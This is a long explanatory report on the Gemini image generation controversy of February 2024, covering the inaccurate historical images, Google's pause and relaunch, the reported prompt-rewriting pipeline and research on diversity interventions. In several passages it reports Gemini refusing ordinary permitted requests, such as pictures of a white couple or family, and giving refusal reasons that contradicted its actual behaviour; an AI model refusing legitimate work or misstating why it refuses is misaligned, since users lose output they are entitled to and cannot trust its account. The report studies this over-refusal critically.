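# Google's Gemini image generation controversy of February 2024 and the company's response

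## The images, the pause and the relaunch, February to August 2024

In February 2024 Gemini, Google's AI assistant, generated images of Nazi-era German soldiers and American Founding Fathers as people of colour, and refused some requests for pictures of white people. Users posted the results on X, which set off a political dispute over bias in AI products. Google stopped the app from generating images of people on February 22, apologised the next day, and announced the feature's return with a new image model on August 28. People have since argued about how the system came to produce such images, why Google released it in that state, and what an image model should show when a request doesn't specify race or sex.

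### The app and the image model

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt, which can come from a user or another program. Imagen 2, the Google model that made the February pictures, was a diffusion model. It started from random visual noise and removed the noise in steps until it had a picture that fit the prompt. It had learned how words relate to pictures by training on images with descriptions.

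The Gemini app is separate from the image model, Imagen 2. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* describes the app as an interface to a large language model, a system that produces text by predicting the next words. When a user typed a request for a picture into the chat, the app used Imagen 2 to generate it. A language model in that position can also change the user's words before they reach the image model (prompt rewriting), so the app itself can affect the picture. Google also offered Imagen 2 through other products, including ImageFX, an experimental tool for making pictures, and Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses.

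Google added image generation to its chatbot app on February 1, 2024, when the app was still called Bard. According to the launch post, *Bard’s latest updates*, the feature was free and available in English in most countries, with safeguards against violent and sexually explicit content and filters against pictures of named people. In a companion post, *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*, Google said it had also done extensive adversarial testing and red teaming, in which testers deliberately tried to make the model produce bad results. Bard became Gemini on February 8, according to Google's *Release Notes*. Complaints about the images surged less than two weeks later.

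### What users saw

Some of the first complaints concerned images of present-day people. A former Google engineer wrote on X that it was "embarrassingly hard" to make Gemini acknowledge that white people exist, and posted the images it produced when asked for a Swedish woman and an American woman, among others. Nearly all the women shown appeared to be women of colour. On February 21, Robertson reported for The Verge, in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, that right-wing accounts then took up the criticism and moved on to historical subjects.

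The historical images made the controversy famous. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* described screenshots in which Gemini answered a request for a German soldier of 1943 with what looked like Black, Asian and Indigenous soldiers in Nazi uniform. A colleague of Robertson's tried a version of the request and got a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) examined a viral post showing four responses to a request for a portrait of a Founding Father: a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another dark-skinned man, all in colonial dress. The same account posted images of a Black woman and a non-white man as Vikings, and of an Indian woman and a Black man as popes. Robertson asked for a US senator from the 1800s and received what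 appeared to be three women of colour and an Asian American man, with the word "diverse" in the accompanying text.

These cases differ in historical accuracy, meaning how well a picture matches who was actually present. The senators are plainly wrong, since no woman sat in the Senate until 1922, and Robertson objected that pictures like these erase the discrimination that had kept women and minorities out. The popes and Vikings are less clear-cut. The Washington Post pointed out that the Catholic Church bars women from the papacy, but that several of the cardinals then seen as contenders were Black men from African countries. It also noted that archaeologists have evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. The request for "an American woman" has no historical subject and leaves race open, so the difficulty is how a handful of invented portraits should represent a varied population.

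Gemini also refused prompts that explicitly asked for white people. According to Engadget, a prompt for a glamour shot of a couple worked when users specified "Chinese", "Jewish" or "South African", but when they specified "white", Gemini refused with a message about harmful stereotypes. Other users on X posted examples in which Gemini drew a Black family but not a white one, and drew a scientist as Black or Hispanic but not as white, "Caucasian" or "European".

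Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* reported that in repeated tests by Fox News Digital, Gemini refused to show a picture of a white person, saying this reinforced stereotypes. It at first refused to show a Black person too, but then offered images celebrating the achievements of Black people. It also agreed to show such images for Native Americans and Asians, but said it was "hesitant" to do so for white people because the media had long favoured them. The pictures of Black achievement included Maya Angelou, Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey. These were probably search results, since Google's filters were supposed to stop Imagen 2 from drawing named people and the app had been able to fetch pictures from Google Search since May 2023. If so, the tests are better evidence of how the language model handled race than of how the image generator did.

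How common this was is much harder to establish. Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter asked for a beautiful woman, a handsome man, an engineer, a teacher, a social media influencer and a gay couple, and got white people. Robertson's request for "the Founding Fathers" produced groups of almost exclusively white men. But Engadget's request for "America's founding fathers" produced people of colour in the roles, according to its article *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. The former engineer whose post had helped start the debate told readers that results would vary by user and that Google was probably running experiments all the time, the Daily Dot reported.

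Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* advised scepticism about claims that the problem went beyond historical figures, because the magazine could not reproduce the reported results and other journalists had met refusals for Black and white people alike. Its caution deserves some weight, although the one test it describes took place on the Thursday morning, after Google had switched the feature off. The screenshots prove that the app could produce such pictures and refusals, but they don't show how often it did, because the people who shared them had picked out the striking ones.

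### Google's account of the failure

Google first responded on Wednesday, February 21, with a statement on X acknowledging "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions". The company said Gemini did generate a wide range of people, which was "generally a good thing" because people around the world use it, but that it was "missing the mark here". Google was thus defending the aim and conceding only its application to history. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reproduced a post in which a product manager on the Gemini team made the same distinction. The post said the company would continue to reflect its global users when a prompt was open-ended, and would tune the system further for historical contexts. Neither message addressed the refusals.

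Google kept this position for less than a day. By Thursday morning the New York Post had put one of the pictures on its front page, and Elon Musk, the owner of X, was amplifying the criticism. Google announced that it would pause the generation of images of people and re-release an improved version "soon". The announcement covered only images of people, although some news reports said the whole image tool was going offline. Users who asked for an image of a person got a notice that Google was working on the feature and expected it to return soon.

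Prabhakar Raghavan, Google's senior vice president for knowledge and information, gave a fuller explanation on Friday, February 23. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid the problems of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Google also wanted it to work for users everywhere, and he noted that someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may well want to see a range of people. But he said that a user who names a specific type of person, for example a white vet with a dog or a Black teacher in a classroom, should get exactly that, as should one who asks for people in a particular cultural or historical context.

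By this standard, both kinds of complaint were justified. The prompt for a 1943 soldier included a historical context, and the prompt for a white couple named a specific type of person. The results broke the rule Google said it had meant to follow, so people could call them mistakes without opposing diversity in pictures.

Raghavan then named two faults. The tuning that made Gemini show a range of people had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, refusing some prompts outright and treating harmless ones as sensitive, which researchers call over-refusal. He said the first fault made the model overcompensate and the second made it too conservative, which led to images that were "embarrassing and wrong".

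The two faults Raghavan described match the two kinds of complaint well, but his explanation lacks detail. "Tuning" can mean further training of a model or an instruction that the app adds to every request, and he did not specify which. He did not explain what had changed "over time" in a product that was three weeks old. He also did not describe how the feature was tested before release, or why the tests missed prompts that users found within days.

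Google briefly apologized that the feature "didn't work well" and acknowledged that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive". Raghavan wrote that the company had not wanted Gemini to produce inaccurate historical images or refuse to create images of any particular group. He promised to keep the generation of images of people switched off until Google had improved it significantly and tested it extensively, and to act whenever the company found a problem. He said he could not promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing, inaccurate or offensive results. For news and contested topics, he recommended Google Search, which he described as a separate system.

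Raghavan's post correctly noted that all large language models suffer from hallucinations, instances where the AI "just gets things wrong", but this does not explain the images of soldiers. By his own account, they resulted from a deliberate setting that took effect where it should not have.

### The week after

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, faced questions on Monday, February 26, at the Mobile World Congress, a trade fair in Barcelona. He called the feature "well-intended" but conceded that Google had applied it "too bluntly" to historical figures, according to Carroll, in *Google AI expert tackles inappropriate images and bad actors*. Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024) reported that he hoped to have it back online in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks". Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google’s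 Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024) reported that he attributed the episode to the difficulty of launching a system that handles text and images together, which he said the whole field was grappling with. The relaunch came about five months later than he had forecast, which suggests that the repair was larger than he then believed or that Google raised its standard for a relaunch.

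The same day, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 4.5% to $138.75, cutting its market value by about $70 billion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Google's Image Generation AI's Absurd Response "Nazi Army = Asian Race"*. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* reported a loss of 5.4%, or $96.9 billion, since the pause on Thursday, while the S&P 500 fell 0.3%. Fortune reported a $90 billion selloff. Alphabet fell much more than the index, which suggests a cause specific to the company, and the press named Gemini. However, these figures don't separate the effect of the images from that of broader doubts about Google's AI work, and the drop only took the share price back below $140, where it had last been in early January.

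On Tuesday, February 27, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet and Google, wrote to staff. Semafor first reported the memo, and The Star's *Google CEO blasts ‘unacceptable’ Gemini image generation failure* carries the full text. Raghavan had written of inaccuracy, but Pichai went further and wrote that some responses had "shown bias", which he called "completely unacceptable". He also included Gemini's text answers, some of which had caused offence too. MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* describes one that Musk shared, in which the chatbot found it difficult to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm.

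His memo announced structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process, stronger evaluations and red-teaming, and technical recommendations. Evaluations are standard sets of prompts on which a company scores its model. By listing these measures, he effectively admitted that the fault lay partly in how Google decided a product was ready. He gave no dates for them and did not assign responsibility to anyone.

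Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google and had returned to work on its AI, told an audience at AGI House in San Francisco, "We definitely messed up on the image generation." He said the cause was mostly "not thorough testing". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported the remarks for Fortune on March 4, in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*. Brin added that people had been upset for good reasons, and that Google did not fully know why its model "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it to. He also said the system should already be at least 80% better on the test cases Google had covered, but the public could not check this for pictures of people while the feature was off.

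Brin's remark and the launch post's claim of extensive adversarial testing can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The post described testing for harmful and problematic content, and a team could test thoroughly for violence, pornography and pictures of named people without checking whether images of soldiers from 1943 were historically accurate. The post also concerned Imagen 2, whereas Raghavan attributed the problem to the tuning of the Gemini feature that Google had built on that model.

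### Published principles and Imagen 3

Google published principles for Gemini on July 25, 2024, five months after the pause. Axios first reported them in *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024). By then, Google had also been embarrassed by its AI summaries, which had advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza.

Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* sets out the principles under three headings: "Follow your directions", "Adapt to your needs" and "Safeguard your experience". Gemini should follow instructions within certain limits, without conveying an opinion or set of beliefs unless the user tells it to. It should not judge the user's point of view. Google warned that people might use Gemini to make things that others find offensive, and that such output would not necessarily reflect the company's beliefs, because "Gemini is what you make it". The company wanted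 to reduce refusals over time and have Gemini explain those that remained.

This is a clear change of direction from the February replies about stereotypes and the media's treatment of white people. The *Overview* of the app, which Google updated on the same day, describes the failure in general terms. It explains that a "false positive" occurs when Gemini misreads a reasonable prompt as inappropriate, and that users may get the impression of bias if this happens to only one side of an issue. The principles offer little on the other fault, with no rule for what a picture should show when the user has not specified anyone's race or sex.

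Google brought the feature back on August 28, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). That was 188 days after the pause. In *New in Gemini*, Google announced Imagen 3, a new text-to-image model, for all users of the app, but limited pictures of people to subscribers to the paid plans Gemini Advanced, Business and Enterprise. They would get an "early access version" over the coming days, starting in English. Google ruled out photorealistic, identifiable individuals, any depiction of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

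In the post, Google listed the changes as technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming exercises and "clear product principles". These match Pichai's list fairly closely, but Google included no test results for pictures of people and did not explain how Imagen 3 would handle the prompts that had gone wrong. It stressed that users stay in control and can request changes to a picture, and it repeated Raghavan's caveat that not every image would be perfect. None of the five example prompts for the new model was for a picture of a person. The resulting images showed a baby dragon, a ball gown made of paper napkins, a mountain landscape, an abstract painting and a rose.

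Google then widened access slowly. The release notes list Imagen 3 for the Gemini app on October 9, 2024, but only Gemini Advanced subscribers could generate images of people. They paid $19.99 a month, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024). Business customers with a Gemini add-on followed on October 21. After a pause of about a year, the feature began to work on some free accounts in the last week of February 2025, according to Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*.

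## How ordinary requests became inaccurate images

### What image models draw by default

Google's designers were trying to correct a real fault. Image models learn from captioned pictures that come mostly from American and European web pages, and they repeat the associations in those pictures. This is easiest to see when neither the wording nor the context of a request settles anyone's race or sex. Phan's *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* cites a study in which DALL-E 2, the image model OpenAI released in 2022, drew white men 97% of the time for prompts like "CEO" or "director".

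Models can also exaggerate real differences. Shortly before the Gemini episode, The Washington Post asked Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available model, for a person receiving social services. The model produced only non-white and mostly darker-skinned people, although 63% of food stamp recipients in the United States were white. The pictures lacked statistical accuracy, which is a match between the mix of people across many pictures and the real mix in the group.

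Newer models still have the problem. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared the output of three of them, including Google's Imagen 4 Fast, with US census data. They wrote 150 prompts that each named an occupation, a place or a surname, generated 100 images per prompt with each model, and used another AI model to sort the people by apparent race. All three models under-represented Black people. Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people by 20% on the occupation prompts, and it never reached the census share of Black people on any prompt where that share was above 5%. The sorting was unreliable for Hispanic people because it tended to label faces as Hispanic that human reviewers saw as white, so the true excess of white faces is, if anything, larger than measured.

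### A request's path through the app

A developer can address this by choosing the training pictures more carefully, training the model further, or adding a rule around the finished model. The Post noted that adding a rule is the cheapest option. OpenAI did so in July 2022, when it began changing prompts that asked for a person without specifying race or gender. According to Phan, it added words such as "African" or "Asian" to the prompt. Any such rule, or any training with the same aim, is a diversity intervention.

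Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* gave a second reason for rewriting prompts, unrelated to stereotypes. A chatbot usually has no information about who is asking or what they expect to see, so a mixed set of pictures is more likely to include one that suits them.

*Google's Culture of Fear*, a March 2024 Pirate Wires article by Solana based on interviews with unnamed employees, gives the most detailed account of Google's system. According to the article, when a user asked for a picture, the chat model passed the request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite prompts. Google had trained this rewriter with LoRA, a form of further training that takes little computation because it adjusts only a small set of added parameters. A third language model produced the training examples while following a "preamble" on diversity several pages long. The rewriter could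 thus imitate the preamble's effect without processing it for every request.

In Solana's example, a user asks for a picture of an auto mechanic. The rewriter turns this request into several prompts: a laughing Asian mechanic in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench, and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat. After a safety check for forbidden subjects such as self-harm, children and real people, the image model draws pictures from the rewritten prompts. A second check examines the pictures before the user sees them.

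This works reasonably well for the mechanic. Mechanics come from every group, the user has expressed no preference, and the added details don't contradict the request.

Now suppose the user asks for a German soldier in 1943. Nobody has published the rewritten prompts for this request, but the outcome is easy to reconstruct from the reported steps. The chat model identifies a request for a picture and passes it to the rewriter. Because the request gives an occupation but no race or sex, the rewriter adds them, as it did for the mechanic, and writes prompts for a Black German soldier, an Asian woman in German uniform, and so on. Without these additions, the image model would probably have drawn white men, because the old photographs it was trained on show them, but an explicit "Black" or "Asian" outweighs the effect of those photographs. The safety checks find no child, self-harm or real person,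 so the pictures go to the user.

Every part of this system has worked as designed, but no part checks whether the date and the army already determine what the soldier looked like. That check has to happen before or during the rewriting, because the image model receives a single piece of text and can't distinguish the user's words from the added ones.

Rewriting also helps explain why reporters got such different results from similar requests. A language model's output varies from one run to the next and can change with small differences in wording. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, saw this in DALL-E 3, OpenAI's next image model, where they could read the rewritten prompts. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the rewriter could add the word "diverse", and slightly fewer than half of 20 images showed some variety of skin tone. When they asked for just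 "rich people", it typically didn't add such wording.

They then asked for "a successful person" 20 times and got 20 young white men. None of the rewritten prompts mentioned race, sex or age, so the stereotype came from the image model itself. The same product could therefore overcorrect one request and not correct another at all.

### How much of this is confirmed

Google has confirmed its aim and the failure, but not how the system worked. Raghavan wrote only of "tuning" and didn't mention a rewriting model. The descriptions of the separate rewriter, its training and the preamble all come from Solana's anonymous sources, as does one employee's estimate that "probably half of our engineering hours" went on this work. Solana was openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, which is a reason for caution about his wording, but the technical description is specific and resembles what OpenAI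 was already doing.

Before that article appeared, outsiders had to infer the method from the pictures. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, told The Washington Post that Google might be adding hidden ethnic terms to prompts, or generating more pictures than it displayed and showing those with darker skin first. The second method can only promote pictures that the model has already generated. An image model would seldom produce an Asian woman when asked for a German soldier of 1943, so added terms are the better explanation.

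Users also questioned Gemini about itself. The Daily Wire's *Just When You Think The Google Gemini AI Story Can't Get Any Worse, It Does* described an exchange about a picture of a leprechaun in which the chatbot, "after some prodding", said it had added words like "diverse" and specified ethnicities and genders. This is weak evidence, because a language model asked to explain its own workings will produce a plausible account whether or not it has access to them, and a user who keeps pressing a theory will often get it confirmed.

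A screenshot collected by Know Your Meme is stronger evidence, because the user had not asked how the system worked. He had asked for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. Gemini declined and instead offered a text description that would include "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", though he had mentioned none. The most likely explanation is that the chat model had received an instruction about diversity along with his request. That fits prompt rewriting in general, but it is a little harder to reconcile with Solana's version, in which the additions happen later, in a separate model.

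### Refusals

Platformer attributed Gemini's refusals, like its inaccurate images, to the rewriting of prompts, but Raghavan treated the refusals as a separate fault. Over-refusal returns no picture, rather than one with the wrong people in it. Google could have removed every diversity instruction and still had an app that refused to draw a white couple.

Gemini's stated reasons for refusing requests did not match its behaviour. When asked for a white family, it replied that it was "unable to generate images that specify ethnicity or race", according to a screenshot that Fox Business described. Yet users got pictures of Black families, and if the reported pipeline is right, another part of the product was adding ethnicities to prompts.

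In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) cited Gemini's refusals as an example of over-refusal and built a large test for it. They used language models to write 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky, such as one for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in Minecraft, and 1,785 harmful prompts. They ran the harmful prompts and a sample of 1,800 harmless ones on several image models. Models that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly).

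The results also show that the software around an image model can greatly change how often it refuses requests. DALL-E 3 refused 7.5% of harmless prompts about individual privacy through its developer interface and 88% through ChatGPT. Imagen 3, the model Google used for Gemini's relaunch, refused 36%. Everyday rates would be lower, since Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model had often refused.

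Gemini refused to draw white families but drew Black ones, which general overcaution can't explain. Its safety training may have contained more examples in which a request for white people was a sign of racist intent, so that the word "white" came to trigger refusals. That would fit the refusal messages about harmful stereotypes, but Google has published nothing that would confirm it or rule it out.

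### What a diversity instruction costs in accuracy

Researchers could not test Gemini while Google had switched off its generation of pictures of people. In July 2024, Wan, Wu and colleagues therefore reproduced the problem in other models for their paper *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They assembled 756 records, each describing a group of participants in a historical event and the races or sexes present among them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, proposed the events and labelled the groups using passages from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 of the records and found about 93% correct.

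They then asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures of each group, first with a plain prompt and then with one of two diversity instructions. One asked for people "from diverse gender / racial groups". The other added that anyone could belong to the group regardless of gender, skin colour or race. They used a face classifier to classify the people in the pictures for comparison with the record.

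On average, the instructions lowered historical accuracy by 11.03% and raised the divergence from the real level of diversity by 181.66%. The second number sounds like a catastrophe, but it is a relative change, and it matches the average for DALL-E 3 alone. For sex, DALL-E 3's divergence rose from 5.22 to about 21 points, roughly a fourfold increase from a very low start. For race it rose from 18.98 to about 30 points. Since the classifier uses seven racial categories, this means that a typical picture went from 1.3 racial groups too many to about 2.1. (The published table gives identical scores on sex for both image models under one of the instructions, which looks like a copying error, but DALL-E 3's result under the other instruction is almost the same.)

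Plain prompts also produced many errors. With no added instruction, DALL-E 3 was right about the presence or absence of a racial group only 65% of the time. Some of these errors may come from the classifier, and some from OpenAI's prompt rewriting, which Cheng and colleagues had to suppress with a special prefix. Wan and colleagues used the default settings and don't mention suppressing the rewriting, so their baseline may already include a mild diversity intervention. If so, they understated how much such interventions reduce accuracy.

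In the race records, the instructions made the pictures more diverse in 54.7% of cases. Accuracy fell in about two-thirds of those cases but not in the rest.

Image models also get history wrong when used without a company's app. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) ran three open models directly. They generated 30,000 images from prompts such as "a person listening to music in the 18th century", combining 100 everyday activities with ten periods from the 17th century to the 21st. White people were generally over-represented, though less so in the 21st century. One of the models, FLUX.1, drew too many men even for cooking, and too many women for education in the 17th and 18th centuries. An automated check also flagged modern objects or other anachronisms in a quarter of one model's pictures of the 1930s.

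Judging whether a group is over-represented requires a baseline, but no records show who cooked or listened to music across the world in each century. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić asked GPT-4o to estimate a plausible mix of race and sex for every activity and period. They checked its estimates against published statistics for education, farming and work, and found an average error of 4.64 percentage points. Those statistics don't include race, so the check used continents instead, and the racial estimates remain untested. The prompts also named no country. The right mix for a person farming in the 17th century depends entirely on where the farm is, so GPT-4o had to make assumptions about location. The results can reveal gross distortions, such as men doing nearly all the cooking, but they can't support fine comparisons between racial groups.

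### Building in a test for context

The obvious remedy is to have the rewriter check the facts before it adds anyone. Wan and colleagues tried two versions of this with DALL-E 3. In one, a language model first wrote down what it had learned about the people at the event. In the other, it read relevant Wikipedia passages. In both, it then added the facts to the image prompt alongside the diversity instruction. For comparison, they also told a language model only to think step by step. These are the results with the second of their two instructions.

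| Prompt given to DALL-E 3 | Accuracy, race (%) | Accuracy, sex (%) | Excess diversity, race (points) | Excess diversity, sex (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.90 | 78.36 | 18.98 | 5.22 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.39 | 69.72 | 31.01 | 21.13 |
| Instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 62.92 | 71.83 | 23.51 | 22.62 |
| Instruction and facts from memory | 60.89 | 78.08 | 26.28 | 10.38 |
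| Instruction and facts from Wikipedia | 69.46 | 79.25 | 14.40 | 0.94 |

Looking up the facts more than restored the lost accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning recovered much of the accuracy on race but did little for sex. Wan and colleagues explain that the language model could correctly work out that only men had taken part, then still plan to include women because it was following the diversity instruction. A system therefore needs both the relevant fact and a rule that gives the fact priority over that instruction.

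The Wikipedia result probably somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the test's correct answers also came from Wikipedia, through the same search procedure the repaired system used. Even at 69% accuracy on race, many pictures are still wrong, and the method will help less with events whose participants nobody has documented.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a better-worded instruction is unlikely to be enough. The paper treats Gemini's images of soldiers as a symptom of a wider habit in AI research of counting any difference in the treatment of groups as bias. The researchers found that a model would do well on 32 of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models by ignoring group differences. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for treating groups differently and half for treating them alike.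 One question asks which job applicant's headgear an American employer may ban; the law protects a hijab but not a baseball cap.

Wang and colleagues tested ten language models on the questions. Two of them, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o, had scored 0.95 or more out of 1 on the older tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones, where guessing yields 0.33. More capable models were better at treating groups differently only when a question called for it, but no better at recognising real differences. When the researchers added instructions to be unbiased, the models generally got worse at recognising those differences. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would now answer that they were not. Instructions to pay more attention to group differences led models to draw distinctions where none belonged. For factual questions, Wang and colleagues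 recommend looking up the answer, the same fix that worked for DALL-E 3.

These were text questions, so they don't directly test image generation. But the reported prompt rewriter was a language model instructed to add diversity, and the images of soldiers show the kind of error that such a model would produce.

Some newer methods leave the prompt unchanged and intervene inside the image model. In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first looked for the parts of a model that determine the race or sex of the person in a picture. They generated pairs of pictures from prompts that differed only in that attribute, copied the output of one internal layer from the second run into the first, and measured how far the first picture moved towards the second. A few layers had most of the effect (four in the model FLUX.1-dev). For each attribute, they then learned a direction, a list of numbers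 that shifts the model towards one group, and added it at those layers early in generation, when the picture's main features take shape.

FairFlow was tested on portraits of people in 100 occupations. The portraits were scored from 0, when they all showed a single group, to 1, when every group appeared equally often. FairFlow raised the average score from 0.128 to 0.548 on FLUX.1-dev and from 0.148 to 0.582 on Stable Diffusion 3, with little loss of picture quality. It added 0.056 seconds per image on Stable Diffusion 3, compared with about six seconds for a prompt-based method.

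This produces variety faster and more reliably than rewriting prompts does. By itself, it would not prevent another inaccurate picture of a 1943 soldier, because a nudge towards Asian women would change that picture just as it changes a picture of a mechanic. It would also leave no rewritten prompt for users or reporters to find. Chen and colleagues suggest that a provider could adjust the strength of the nudge when a request depends on facts, but they tested no historical prompts, and FairFlow has no step for recognising them.

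## Rival explanations of why Google released it

Google's leaders said the feature was reasonable but badly tuned and poorly tested. That did not explain why a company with Google's money and staff had released it. Critics of Google's culture said its employees shared one political outlook or were afraid to object. Former employees described a rushed launch. Defenders of the feature's aim said Google had pursued that aim with a crude method and without the people who could have refined it.

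### Google's leaders: a sound aim and too little testing

The executives never denied that the variety was deliberate. Fortune (2024) reported that Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, linked the design of its image generation to the company's AI principles. According to Carroll, Hassabis said Google had designed the feature to reflect its broad user base.

An inconsistency in Gemini's filters supports the claim that the historical results were a mistake. The NPR reporter Allyn (2024) noted that Gemini blocked images of Nazis but produced one for a 1940s German soldier. Someone at Google had evidently treated Nazi imagery as offensive but had not tested what the app would draw when a user described the same soldier in other words.

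According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Brin said that anyone who tests ChatGPT or Grok deeply will also find answers that "feel far left". If so, the politics of Google's staff can't be the whole cause. But Brin gave no test results, and he was talking about text, not images.

### Critics of Google's culture: the product did what Google built it to do

The statistician Nate Silver disputed Google's account. He wrote that Vikings and hockey players are ordinary things to ask for, so Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed", and he wondered how such a large company had approved it.

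Ben Thompson, who quoted Silver in his business newsletter Stratechery, at first blamed timidity, arguing that Google was so afraid of being accused of bias that it was willing to falsify history. He changed his mind after seeing Gemini's text answers, including a refusal to help promote meat and a comparison of libertarians to Stalin. A timid company, he reasoned, would not volunteer such opinions. He concluded that years of monopoly in search had let people at Google believe they had "not just the right but the obligation" to tell users what to think. He wanted Google to remove employees who used the company for politics and the managers who had let them, including Pichai.

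Quillette's *Google and the Gemini Debacle* put more emphasis on employees' reluctance to speak up. Google had fired the engineer James Damore in 2017 over a memo that criticised its diversity policies, and had given up a military AI contract after employees protested. An employee who noticed the strange pictures could reasonably conclude that objecting was dangerous, or that nobody would listen.

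Former employees told a similar story in *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, a Free Press article by Block and Reingold (2024). Shaun Maguire, a partner at Google's investment arm from 2016 to 2019, said he was "not shocked at all" by the images. Others said engineers had to list the effect of even tiny software fixes on diversity, equity and inclusion. A former AI researcher said the model was "just a reflection of the people who trained it".

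Almost everyone Solana interviewed used the phrase "culture of fear," but he considered the politics only a symptom. The main problem, in his view, was that nobody was in charge. By his account, teams rarely worked together, and human resources, one of the few departments that connected them, had filled the gap with its own priorities.

Politicians and competitors took the argument further. *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the rival chatbot Grok, called Krawczyk "a big part of why Google's AI is so racist and sexist". House Republicans shared the New York Post's front page with the caption "Joe Biden's America". On March 2, the House Judiciary Committee (2024) announced that its Republican chairman, Jim Jordan, had demanded Alphabet's documents on how it created and trained Gemini.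 The committee was investigating whether the government had pressed technology companies to censor speech, and it cited reports that the Biden White House may have influenced the model.

Neither charge fits well with the other evidence. Solana, who was as hostile to Google's diversity policies as Musk, found nobody who could name one person responsible. OpenAI had been adding diversity to prompts since July 2022, so Google could have adopted the practice without instruction from the White House.

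### Former employees: a rushed launch

WIRED published the broadest reporting from inside the company in March 2025, after speaking to more than 50 current and former employees, as Quartz noted. One of them, Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge of the Gemini app, said Google had given her team 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT and had asked for "quality over speed, but fast".

Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) summarised WIRED's reporting on testing. Google's responsible innovation team normally took months to review an AI system, but the company pressed it to review Bard faster. Reviewers worked evenings and weekends and still couldn't keep up with new models and features. When some raised concerns that might have delayed Bard, managers overruled them.

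The image generator came later, and employees who tested an uncensored version of it found racist stereotypes. The prompt "rapist", for example, tended to produce dark-skinned people. According to one former employee, the testers asked for more time to fix such problems and urged the product team to block all pictures of people. Google launched the feature with the ability to generate people, then blocked such pictures three weeks later.

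According to Benzinga, insiders told The Verge in March 2024 that testing had missed the faulty responses because Google was rushing the release. They said Google had used an older image model to launch sooner. They also said that Hassabis's researchers, who built the models, were not aligned with Raghavan's organisation, which put them into products.

Fox Business' *Former Google employee* quotes an anonymous source who blamed the company's incentives. The source said that employees were promoted for launching products, while fairness teams had no power to make product teams accept their tests. The source also alleged that the head of responsible innovation had edited a review that called Bard unsafe before passing it to senior management. She defended her decision by saying that the usual review steps did not apply because Bard was a preview. Google said the claims were old, came from a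 single former employee and did not accurately describe its launches.

If Google released the tool out of haste and disorder, that may also answer the critics who blamed its culture. Kantrowitz (2024) wrote in *Inside the Crisis at Google* that culture-war accounts overestimated the company's "organizational coherence".

### Defenders of the aim: a crude method

Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, thought Google had legitimate reasons to vary the people in its pictures but had mistakenly treated race only as a matter of stereotypes, when it is sometimes a matter of history. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told him that the intervention "wasn't exactly elegant". Willner thought the problem could be solved with a lot of work, but that Google's staff had probably lacked the time and resources to do it.

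Margaret Mitchell gave the fullest version of this view in an essay for Time. She wrote that good practice in AI ethics begins with listing the ways people will foreseeably use or misuse a product, then considering who benefits or suffers in each case. She credited Google with foreseeing that its model would show too many white people in neutral or positive roles, but said it applied a single remedy to every request and overlooked historical pictures, an obvious use. She guessed that the people best at anticipating uses, such as social scientists, had less power than the engineers.

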